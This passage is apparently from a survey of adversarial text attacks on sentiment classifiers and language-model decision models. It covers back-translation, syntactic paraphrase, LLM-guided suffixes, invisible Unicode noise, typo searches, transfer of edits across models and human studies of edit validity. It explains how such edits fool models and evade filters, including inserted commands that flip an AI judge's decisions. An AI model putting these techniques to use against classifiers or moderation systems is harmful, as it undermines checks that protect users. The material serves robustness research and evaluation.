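When a question was negated, the models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. If sentiment classification worked the same way, "not" would be least likely to change the label of an emphatic review. But the comparison is loose, because the negation in these tests is in the question, whereas in an edited review it is in the text the model has to judge. A model might also reasonably take an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a mistake.

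*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that models were significantly less accurate on negated prompts. It measured how far the scores moved as well, which showed that models responded to the negation even when their answer stayed the same. In a sentiment classifier, "not" would then lower the old label's margin, but not below zero. A tester who records only labels would miss this partial response.

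*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on sentences with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". A test on reviews should therefore include "unimpressive" as well as "not impressive".

The closest recent sentiment test used Spanish posts about the 2024 Mexican elections. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse*, Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 917 positive or negative posts with the opposite sentiment. The models could add negations but also change the tone, emojis, hashtags or sentence structure. The researchers scored each rewrite against the opposite of the original label, which avoids the mistake described above.

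GPT-4.1-mini was the most stable of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, which are much smaller than current leading models, did clearly worse on the rewritten posts. However, each model wrote three rewrites of a post, picked one and then classified it, so a low score could mean either that the model misclassified a good rewrite or that the rewrite hadn't reversed the sentiment. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures this whole process and isn't an externally validated benchmark.

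Language models may also change more than they need to when they reverse a sentiment, which makes the new label easier to recognise. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for the smallest edit that would turn this negative review positive: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." In the paper's sample exchange, the model returns "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which keeps only four of the original eleven words. Changing "dull" to "fresh" and "predictable" to "unpredictable", and adding "never" before "failed", would have been enough. That version would also be a harder test because the classifier would have to handle the negation in "never failed".

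There is therefore little direct evidence on how current models handle "not" in English reviews. The failures on negated questions are a reason to test this, but they don't show how often models misclassify the sentiment of such reviews.

### Back-translation, step by step

A back-translation attack needs no list of important words and no synonyms. It works as follows:

1. A translation model turns the English review into another language, such as Czech.
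2. A second model translates the Czech into English without seeing the original, so anything that the Czech text failed to convey is lost.
3. The attacker sends the new English version to the classifier.

Back-translation usually changes vocabulary more than structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, translated sentences into Czech and back, and 28.7% of the results kept the same broad sentence structure. In one film review, "far more pleasurable" came back as "much more enjoyable", and the classifier's prediction changed although the sentiment was the same. In another, "frailty" became "weakness" and "ruthlessness" became "recklessness", which alters the description of the character without clearly changing the opinion of the film.

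Translation is most likely to change the sentiment when it depends on an unusual word, an idiom or a small function word. A translator that tends to produce common words may turn "spellbinding" into "interesting", which keeps the topic but loses most of the praise. It may also translate "not half bad" literally or drop "hardly". One such error is less likely to change the overall sentiment of a long review than that of a single sentence.

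A single back-translation is a fixed edit, since the translator doesn't use the classifier's output. But translation models can produce many versions of the same sentence, because they build a translation word by word and keep several promising candidates as they go. An attacker can try the ten most probable versions on the classifier until one flips the label. If each version had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, ten versions would give a 40% chance and fifty would give 92%. Real versions often differ by only a word or two, so they tend to succeed or fail together and the gain is smaller.

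This selection also favours bad translations. Suppose 950 of 1,000 back-translations keep the sentiment and 50 lose it. The classifier changes its answer on 20 of the faithful ones, which are errors, and on 40 of the others, where the change is correct. An attacker who looks only at the answers would count 60 successes, although only 20 are valid. Bad translations make up two-thirds of these apparent successes, compared with 5% of all the translations.

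Asking for more varied translations can make the problem worse. When Iyyer and colleagues tried a method that forces the translations to differ more from each other, people judged that 49% of its output wasn't a paraphrase of the original at all.

### Paraphrase under a chosen syntax

Iyyer and colleagues built the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which lets the attacker choose the structure of the new sentence. They trained it on more than 50 million pairs of sentences produced by back-translation. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of both sentences in each pair, and the network learned to produce one sentence from the other and the desired structure.

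To paraphrase a review sentence, the attacker picks a template that gives only the top two levels of the grammatical structure, such as "a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase". One network expands the template into a full structure, and another rewrites the sentence to fit it. With this template, the networks turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The paraphrase keeps every word that carries the opinion, but the classifier mislabeled it.

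Some templates don't suit the sentence. One review called a film "moody" and "heartbreaking" and then praised its style, but the paraphrase dropped both words and started with "so he 's filmed in a natural, unforced style". To remove the worst paraphrases, a filter rejects any that share too few word sequences with the original or differ too much from it in meaning.

Iyyer and colleagues tested back-translation and SCPN paraphrasing on SST sentences against an LSTM with 83.1% clean accuracy. For each sentence, they took the ten most probable back-translations and generated paraphrases from ten random templates. A sentence counted as broken if the LSTM had labelled the original correctly but got at least one new version wrong. To check validity, they asked three paid workers to label each of 100 successful edits per method.

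| Method | Sentences broken | Edits that kept the label | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |

Accuracy under attack was about 63% with back-translation and 41% with SCPN, assuming that the shares of broken sentences refer to all sentences and that the LSTM was as accurate on them as on the test set. Multiplying each broken share by the share of valid edits gives a corrected broken share of roughly 14% for back-translation and 32% for SCPN.

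People sometimes disagree with the official label even when a sentence is unedited. In Gardner and colleagues' test, they did so for about 6% of original IMDB reviews, so the edits may not explain all of the shortfall in validity. SCPN's lead in validity is also uncertain, because 100 edits per method is a small sample and the order reversed on a second task, which compared pairs of simple sentences.

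The attack also had ten tries at each sentence. A sentence counts as broken if any of them fooled the LSTM, so an attacker who could send only one back-translation would have succeeded on between 2% and 20% of the sentences. The published figures don't narrow that range.

Retraining the LSTM on SCPN paraphrases made the SCPN attack less successful and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.0%. But the training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, so paraphrases with other structures might still have fooled the classifier. Retraining on back-translations gave almost no protection and lowered clean accuracy to 82.3%.

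These are the main measured results for back-translation attacks on sentiment classifiers, and they come from one language pair, an old translation system and an LSTM. The 20.2% is best read as a historical figure, because a current translator would probably preserve the sentiment more often and a current classifier would probably make fewer errors on the reworded text.

Back-translation can also work as a defence. *Lost In Translation* (2023) ran six attacks on film reviews, then translated the attacked reviews into other languages and back. On average, the round trip undid more than 66% of the successful attacks in at least one language. This makes sense because searched attacks usually leave the margin only just below zero. But the defender doesn't know in advance which language will work for a given review, and the share fell when more languages had to agree. Round trips may also damage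 reviews that haven't been attacked.

### Rewriting by a language model

An attacker can ask a large language model to reword a review while keeping its opinion, without needing a translator or a parser. As with back-translation, a single rewrite is a fixed edit, but an attacker who asks for fifty and keeps the one that fools the classifier is running a search.

The classifier's scores can also steer the writing itself. In 2024, Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, in *Semantic Stealth*, used this approach to attack distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on IMDB. Their attack leaves the review as it is and adds a passage at the end:

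1. A language model receives the review and an instruction to paraphrase it without changing its meaning.
2. The model proposes several likely tokens for the next position in the paraphrase.
3. The attack appends each candidate to the review and the passage so far, and sends each version to the classifier.
4. It keeps the token that most lowers the score of the correct label, and repeats the process until the passage reaches a set length.

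Testing ten candidates at each position in a 40-token passage takes 400 queries. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

An early version had no instruction to paraphrase and often produced nonsense or repeated words of the opposite sentiment, such as "It works perfectly well fine it works perfect perfect perfect perfect". If that follows a negative review, the label "positive" is not clearly wrong, since half of the text is now praise. The instruction to paraphrase is meant to prevent this, but the search still rewards any token that pulls the score away from the correct label, and words of the opposite sentiment do that most directly.

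Fluency was also a problem. When the attack chose from a fixed number of candidates at every step, some were very improbable, which led to fragments such as "unnotice" and "sequal". Roa and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a minimum probability, which leaves a single candidate when only one is plausible. The attack then has fewer ways to hurt the classifier, but Roa and colleagues hoped its text would be harder for readers and perplexity filters to detect.

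## Tests with fixed and transferred edits on recent language models

Most unusual text a classifier receives comes from people who aren't searching for its weaknesses, and fixed edits measure how well it classifies such text. Transferred edits are found by searching for another model's weaknesses, so they measure how far the two models share them. Neither test is designed to find the edits that would cause the classifier the most errors, so neither measures its worst-case performance.

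A small teaching study by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, is a typical fixed-edit test. Their spam filter, a fine-tuned distilBERT, had 98.75% accuracy on unedited messages. They changed "URGENT" to "URG3NT", added stray spaces and appended "Thanks for your time", recording the spam probability after each step. The probability usually changed little, and no spam message passed as legitimate. Because the test used only a handful of messages and didn't search for effective edits, even an easily fooled classifier would be expected to produce this result.

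Some tests of random noise measured changes in embeddings, not labels. In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) compared the embeddings of IMDB reviews and learners' essays before and after corrupting the text. For essays with one kind of noise, the average cosine similarity was 0.98 for BERT and for an OpenAI embedding model, but 0.50 for Llama 3. They concluded that the first two were robust. However, their noise included replacing words with antonyms, and a model that barely distinguishes a word from its antonym is poorly suited to classifying sentiment.

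### An invisible character after every letter

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. After every character of a question, they inserted one, two or three variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally set which of two forms the preceding character takes. With one insertion per character, a model receives "the" as six tokens, three for the letters and three for the selectors.

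The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | No noise | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
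| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only six points when half of its input was junk, and it still solved most problems when three quarters of it was junk. Llama 3.1 could hardly read the text. Model family mattered more than size, although larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family.

Regular noise was much easier to read than varied noise. In one setting, Qwen3 30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the same selector appeared every time, and 2.2% when the selectors were chosen at random from all 256. With one selector per character, adding a long, irrelevant introduction cut the thinking version's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%, but did no harm in clean text. A long review might suffer in the same way, unless its repetition makes up for the words the model misses.

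### How the models recover the words

The noise breaks words into letters and puts junk between the letters. Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of splitting alone by feeding the models clean questions, one character per token. Qwen3 32B's score fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Word fragments cause a fine-tuned BERT to fail, but these larger models can evidently put a word together from its letters.

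Recent language models have more trouble with misleading tokens than with small ones. With one visible "A" inserted per character, the accuracy of Qwen3 30B fell to 3.2%, lower than with two. The tokenizer had merged many of the "A"s with neighbouring characters, so the model no longer received the original letters separately. Forcing one token per character removed this anomaly.

To deal with the junk, a model can write out the clean question before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the answers of Qwen3 30B, with thinking switched off and one selector per character:

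| What the model wrote first | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question, restored correctly | 22.4% | 93% |
| The question, with errors | 44.9% | 28% |
| No restored question | 32.7% | 33% |

Questions that are easy to restore may also be easy to solve, so the table alone doesn't prove that restoring them helps. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. An instruction to remove the meaningless characters raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

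When the models restored the text, they wrote "the" as one ordinary token, as if they had already recognised the word, rather than skipping every second character. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesise that the network's layers gradually filter out the noise, and they found attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from other tokens) that concentrated on the real characters. The 33% success rate without a restored question seems to support this hypothesis, but that category also included answers that translated the question. The prompts for Qwen were in Chinese, so some of those answers may have started with a clean Chinese version.

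A sentiment classifier that returns only a label can't write anything out first, so it would have to rely on the hidden filtering. Its task is also easier, because a single recovered adjective may determine a review's label, while solving a maths problem requires every number. It is unclear which difference matters more.

### The same trick on a small decision model

Laya is a decision model with 421 million parameters that returns a probability for each option. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) applied fixed character edits to 566 test items. The table gives the share of correct answers that a fine-tuned version of Laya lost.

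| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selector after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

The loss closely tracked the increase in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 edits. An override adds very few tokens, while a zero-width space after every character breaks up every word. Part of the loss may come from truncation, because Laya reads at most 512 tokens and an edit that multiplies the tokens could push the end of a longer text past that limit.

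Accents and full-width letters are plainly visible, although Khan and P write that a reader can't see any of these edits. The invisible edits are the easiest to remove. A clean-up step that normalised the text, deleted invisible characters and mapped look-alikes to Latin letters cut the average loss over twelve Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, without measurably reducing accuracy on unedited text. Khan and P wrote that step knowing which tricks they would test. A narrower step, based only on other kinds of attack, left the loss at 23.7%.

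All the items are synthetic, with labels from language models, and every version of Laya shares one underlying network. The items also mix sentiment with other tasks, and the results for character edits combine them all. The 72% is therefore a reason for caution about small models without a clean-up step, but it can't be used to estimate how sentiment classifiers perform in general.

### Why heavy noise can do less than one typo

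DeepSeek-Reasoner could read text containing more junk characters than letters, yet Charmer fooled Llama 2-Chat with two or three edits per sentence. Differences in the models' age and size must explain some of this contrast, and the rest comes from how the experimenters chose the edits. Zhuo and colleagues added the same kind of noise everywhere and averaged the results, while Charmer tries thousands of edits and reports the one that works.

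Lan and colleagues used Jev, a commercial decision model, to build their attacks. Jev correctly answered 49 of their 50 SST-2 sentences in each of two question formats, which gives 98 test cases. Repeating each unchanged request eight times never produced an error. Four paraphrases per case, written without feedback from Jev, caused errors in 2.0% of cases, while Charmer's search caused errors in 94.9%.

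This comparison is imperfect because a paraphrase and a typo are different kinds of edit. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the kind of edit the same. For each question and attack method, a language model first proposed one edit, then revised its proposals using Jev's scores. In a sample of 465 question-method pairs, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. The methods ranged from typos and synonyms to inserted arguments and commands, so neither figure describes typos alone.

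These are the results of each attack on Jev in the 98 SST-2 cases. The label check requires two other language models to both recover the original sentiment. The query counts are averages over SST-2 and three other datasets.

| Attack | Kind of edit | Fooled Jev | Fooled Jev and passed the check | Queries per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
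| SememePSO | words | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | words | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| SCPN | sentence structure | 12.2% | 1.0% | 11 |

SememePSO, which Zang, Qi and colleagues published in 2020, replaces words with others that share a basic unit of meaning. Before the check, it appears to be the second-best attack, far ahead of DeepWordBug. The check removes about four fifths of its successes and puts it behind DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug's typos rarely change what a sentence says, but a word that shares one unit of meaning with "superb" may not be praise.

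Hu and colleagues found similar results for word and sentence edits. Synonyms and paraphrases flipped at most 9.1% of Jev's decisions after a review had removed edits that changed the correct answer. That review, also by language models, rejected 31% of the synonym edits and 27% of the character edits. It was stricter for edits that had fooled at least one model, so the pool may still contain invalid edits that fooled none, which would make the attack success rates slightly too low.

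### Edits that carry over to other models

Lan and colleagues tested the edits they had built on Jev on five other decision models, with no further search. The table shows the results on SST-2 when the models chose between options. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct at first | Fooled | Fooled by an edit that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49 | 46 (93.9%) | 36 (73.5%) |
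| Liquid D1 | 49 | 38 (77.6%) | 19 (38.8%) |
| KEV | 47 | 33 (70.2%) | 16 (34.0%) |
| Bosun | 47 | 32 (68.1%) | 15 (31.9%) |
| AutoTrust | 49 | 37 (75.5%) | 12 (24.5%) |
| OpenJEV | 48 | 31 (64.6%) | 8 (16.7%) |

The edits transfer to other models less well than the results before the check suggest. An edit that really turns a good review into a bad one will change the answer of every competent model, while one that exploits a quirk of Jev often fails elsewhere, so invalid edits make up a larger share of the apparent successes on the other models. The check confirmed 36 of Jev's 46 failures, but only 8 of OpenJEV's 31. With fewer than 50 sentences per model, the exact order of the five models is uncertain, but the drop from Jev to the others is much clearer.

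One edit changed a single letter, turning "god awful" into "god aiful" at the end of a negative review. Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%, and Liquid D1's fell from 100% to 2%. AutoTrust and OpenJEV stayed above 98%.

Charmer, the attack with the most extensive search, lost the most effectiveness when its edits were transferred to other models. Lan and colleagues ran it on only four datasets, including SST-2, because it needs so much computation. On SST-2, counting only edits that passed the check, Charmer fooled Jev in 93.1% of cases and the other five models in 12.9% to 28.2%. TextFooler, which they ran on more tasks, fell from 17.0% to between 4.5% and 13.2%. SCPN's paraphrases fooled Bosun more often than Jev. A long search apparently finds typos closely fitted to one model. AutoTrust's developers trained it to imitate Jev's answers, yet Charmer's edits worked worst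 on it, so a model can learn another's answers without acquiring the same weaknesses.

Changing the question while keeping the same model protected it much less. When Lan and colleagues reused SST-2 edits on Jev but asked it to judge whether a statement was true, the share of edits that worked fell only from 27.0% to 23.5%.

The edits in JevAdvBench transferred far better. They flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions and between 34.0% and 51.7% on eight open models. Inserted text probably accounts for most of this. A flawed argument for the wrong answer flipped 77.2% of Jev's decisions, and a direct command flipped 92.0%. Both are in plain language that any of these models can read, while a typo's effect depends on how a particular model handles the misspelled word. An attacker might get typos or synonyms to transfer better by searching on several models at once, as SEP-Attack does for synonyms.

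### Counting the best of several attempts

The table of six models counts an attack on a sentence as successful if any edited version of the sentence fools the model, and each sentence usually had one version from each of eight methods. The success rate is much lower when every version is counted separately. Of 200 versions that passed the check, 27.0% fooled Jev, but 73.5% of the sentences had at least one such version that fooled it.

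The 200 versions average about four per sentence, and four independent tries with a 27% chance each would succeed at least once 72% of the time. The close agreement is partly luck, since Charmer's versions succeed far more often than the others and several methods may fail on the same sentence. Adding methods can only raise the combined rate, even if each new one is weak, so benchmarks with different numbers of attacks are hard to compare on this measure.

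The higher figure, which counts the best result from eight versions, is fair for an attacker who can query Jev, because they can discard the versions that fail and send one that works. An attacker who built the edits on Jev and has one chance to fool Bosun doesn't know which version to send, so even the checked rate of 31.9% is too optimistic for them.

### A wider set of models

For the final benchmark, Lan and colleagues kept 141 edits from 120 items. They favoured edits that had fooled several of the six models, and a person decided whether each one was valid. They then tested 30 models, 24 of which had played no part in the selection. Every model lost accuracy:

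| Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| OneJev 4B | 76.6% | 57.4% |
| OneJev 9B | 85.8% | 56.0% |
| OneJev 27B | 87.2% | 62.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions (GPT-6 Luna) | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| GLiNER2.5 340M | 49.6% | 46.8% |

The three sizes of OneJev don't show the steady benefit of scale that Zhuo and colleagues found. The largest had the best accuracy on both kinds of text, but the edits lowered its accuracy by more points than the smallest model's. GLiNER2.5 had the lowest ASR of the 24 new models, at 11.4%, but it got half of the unedited items wrong.

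GPT-6 Luna's result is the closest DecisionRobust comes to testing a leading developer's 2026 model on sentiment. But the fall of 13.5 points can't be read as a sentiment result, because the 141 edits cover many tasks and Lan and colleagues break results down by dataset only for the six models they used to select the edits. It is also hard to say whether the figure overstates or understates the model's vulnerability. The selection favoured edits that work on many models, which makes the test harsher than a random sample of Jev's edits. But nobody searched for GPT-6 Luna's own weaknesses, and on Jev that kind of search accounted for most of the effect.

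## Studies with human readers on what is noticed and what changes the meaning

Most of the experiments so far used a similarity score or a language model to check whether an edit kept a review's meaning. But human readers shown the same kinds of edits often see a different sentiment from the one the tester assumed, or wording that no reviewer would have chosen.

### Four questions about one edit

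Researchers can ask readers what sentiment an edited review expresses, whether it means the same as the original, whether it reads naturally, and whether someone has tampered with it. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. TextFooler made the first three edits in the table to film-review sentences from the experiments in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). The answers are my guesses at what most readers would say.

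| Edit | Same label? | Same meaning? | Natural? | Looks tampered with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" | doubtful | no | yes | no |
| "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" | yes | roughly | no | yes |
| "passable date film" to "presentable date film" | yes | nearly | yes | no |
| "wonderful" to "wondreful" | yes | yes | no | more like a typing error |

For someone testing a classifier, the label matters most. Someone who posts fake reviews also needs readers not to suspect anything.

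Xu and colleagues separate what readers notice from what changes the meaning by combining automatic measures with three questions to crowdworkers, about the text's similarity to the original, its fluency and its sentiment. Most of the attacks they tested fooled the classifier, but the language was often unnatural and the attacks did not reliably preserve the original label. Some attacks flipped the classifier's answer by flipping the sentiment itself, which does not really count as fooling it.

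The wording of a question also affects readers' judgments. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced a word-substitution attack now known as GeneticAttack, reports that people found its edited texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. When they asked whether the changes had preserved the meaning, GeneticAttack scored poorly.

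### Tightening an attack until people agree with it

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews and GeneticAttack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful edits at random and collected ten answers on each from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw the original and edited passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

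Human readers' ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's edits and 2.70 for GeneticAttack's. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), which Morris and colleagues had set as the minimum for a valid edit.

Morris and colleagues then looked for automatic similarity limits that matched human judgement. Workers rated pairs of words and rated edited texts at five levels of similarity to the original. From these ratings, Morris and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9 between the old word and the new one, and at 0.98 between the complete texts. They give TextFooler's limit for words as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. They then attacked BERT again using the same search, but with the stricter limits and a grammar checker.

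| Reviews | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits | ASR, original limits | ASR, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to existing synonym attacks when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar.

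That conclusion may slightly overstate the classifiers' robustness, because strict limits also reject good edits. In a random sample of ten attempted attacks on MR, nine succeeded under the original limits and only one under the strict ones. Some of the rejected edits were bad, such as the one that changed "beautifully articulated" portrayals to "terribly jointed" ones. But the strict limits also ruled out "presentable date film", which seems a fair paraphrase. The share of reviews open to a valid synonym attack is therefore probably higher than the figure in the last column, though still far below 85%. The experiment did not test typos.

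Most of the drop came from the limit on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the attack success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. It was 45.0% when they removed only the limit on complete texts, and 15.0% when they removed only the grammar checker. This fits the way similarity scores depend on text length.

The same experiments show that differences in limits can make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but with identical limits on MR, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. It also used far more queries, about 4,432 per sentence under the strict limits, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

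In a separate test, workers saw a shuffled mix of original and edited MR sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They identified 57.0% of TextFooler's edited sentences and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals, for an accuracy of 69.2%. Under the strict limits, their accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The human studies in papers that introduce attacks tend to be very small. TextFooler's had two judges, and BERT-Attack's and BAE's had three each. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through a paid crowdsourcing site. It tested nine word-substitution attacks on distilBERT classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and film-review sentences.

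Each participant first read five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each text, they identified the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more edited texts, first being told how many words had changed and then seeing the originals alongside.

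Participants gave the official label to 88.78% of the unedited texts and 71.86% of the edited ones. They disagreed with about 11% of the labels before any edit, so the attacks account for roughly 17 of the 28 points of disagreement on the edited texts. Participants judged 60.33% of the edited texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered.

The table gives the results for six of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack.

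| Attack | Readers gave the official label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| No attack | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers usually identified the right sentiment despite TextFooler's clumsy synonyms, but they were suspicious of most of the texts. They were less suspicious of BAE's edits, but their sentiment labels for those texts were little better than guesses, so BAE's filters evidently let through many invalid edits.

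FGA does well on both measures, which is surprising given GeneticAttack's low score in the study by Morris and colleagues. This may be partly because FGA changes at most 20% of the words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts from most of the other attacks with up to 40% changed. They found that suspicion rose with the share of words changed, but the share of correct labels did not fall, perhaps because replacing one adjective can be enough to reverse the sentiment of a short review.

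An attacker who needs both the right sentiment and an unsuspecting reader has a harder task than one who needs only one of these. Based on the two column totals alone, between 11.5% and 39.7% of the edited texts could have met both conditions. If the conditions were independent, the share would be about 29%.

The clarity of a text's meaning best predicted whether readers suspected it. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They were less good at finding the changed words. They marked 45.28% of these in the texts they suspected, and found 52.38% when they knew how many to look for.

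One finding by Dyrmishi and colleagues may result from a coding mistake. They report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%). But the question was whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as a report of errors, then bad grammar actually made readers more suspicious, as one would expect. That mistake would also explain why BERT-Attack has the lowest grammar error rate of the nine attacks when readers saw only the edited text (23.7%) but the highest when they compared it with the original (55.4%).

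*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large share of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and that the usual similarity checks are far from sufficient to remove them.

### Visible typos and invisible substitutions

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character attacks because readers spot them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) lets us compare character attacks with other kinds, although it edited academic papers and targeted language models that review them. In the first test, 31 master's and doctoral students saw an original paper alongside an edited version and tried to tell which was edited. In the second, they saw only an edited paper, knew what kind of attack to look for, and had to mark the paragraph that contained it.

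| Attack | Example | Picked the edited paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | a misspelling of "conjunction" | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | "c&onjunction" | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | "model" to "paragon" | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | "implicit" to "explicit" | 50% | 8% |

Students who said they couldn't tell made up 55% of the answers for DeepWordBug and 72% for BERT-Attack, so the figures for picking the paper must leave them out. Students therefore often missed misspellings in an ordinary comparison of two long papers, though they nearly always found the same ones when looking for them. A typo in a one-sentence review would be harder to miss.

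The typo does little harm to readers who notice it, because they can easily recover "conjunction". The swap of "implicit" for "explicit" reads naturally but reverses a technical claim. *Breaking the Reviewer* nevertheless describes BERT-Attack's edits as preserving the meaning. The automatic similarity measure, BERTScore, barely differed between the two attacks, averaging 0.983 for BERT-Attack and 0.982 for DeepWordBug. One example is not enough to tell how often BERT-Attack reverses a meaning, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the wrong label to 29% of the reviews it had edited, compared with 11% of unedited ones.

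This weakens the case for treating an attack as better because it is hard to notice. Some substitutions escape notice because they are good synonyms, and others because they turn the text into an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. A study in which readers judge only whether the text looks altered will give both the same score.

### Readers who know that something is wrong

Participants in these studies knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and in the tests of suspicion about half had been altered. The share is presumably much smaller on a real review site, so a reader's suspicion would be correct less often. If 10 of 1,000 reviews contained an attack and readers suspected reviews at the rates Dyrmishi and colleagues found, they would suspect 6 of the 10, along with 212 of the 990 ordinary reviews. Customers who aren't looking for edits would probably suspect fewer of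 both.

Other features of the study designs make the edits look worse than an attacker's typical output. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with different proportions of changed words, up to 40%, whereas BERT-Attack needed to change only about 4% of the words in a long review to fool BERT. The texts Dyrmishi and colleagues used also had at most 50 words, and Morris and colleagues tested suspicion only on single sentences. A strange word is easier to notice in such short texts than in an average IMDB review, although a reader of a long review also has more chances to find one.

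The judges also add noise. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating of meaning, which doesn't encourage careful reading. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale, so an average of 3.28 can hide a lot of disagreement. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a few easy questions in future to screen out careless workers. Dyrmishi and colleagues used attention checks for their paid participants.

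The attacks in the two large sentiment studies all date from 2020 or earlier, or are close variants of attacks that do, and they targeted small fine-tuned classifiers. The 60% rate of suspicion therefore describes older methods. An attack that uses a current language model to write its edits could well produce more natural text.

### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

*Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack of that kind, in which a language model writes the edited text without querying the target. Four people judged the label of each text and rated its meaning and naturalness from 1 to 5. The paper reports that the edited texts preserved the original meaning and read more naturally. But the classifiers detected sensitive or toxic text rather than sentiment, and a study with four judges, run by the attack's own developers, is weak evidence.

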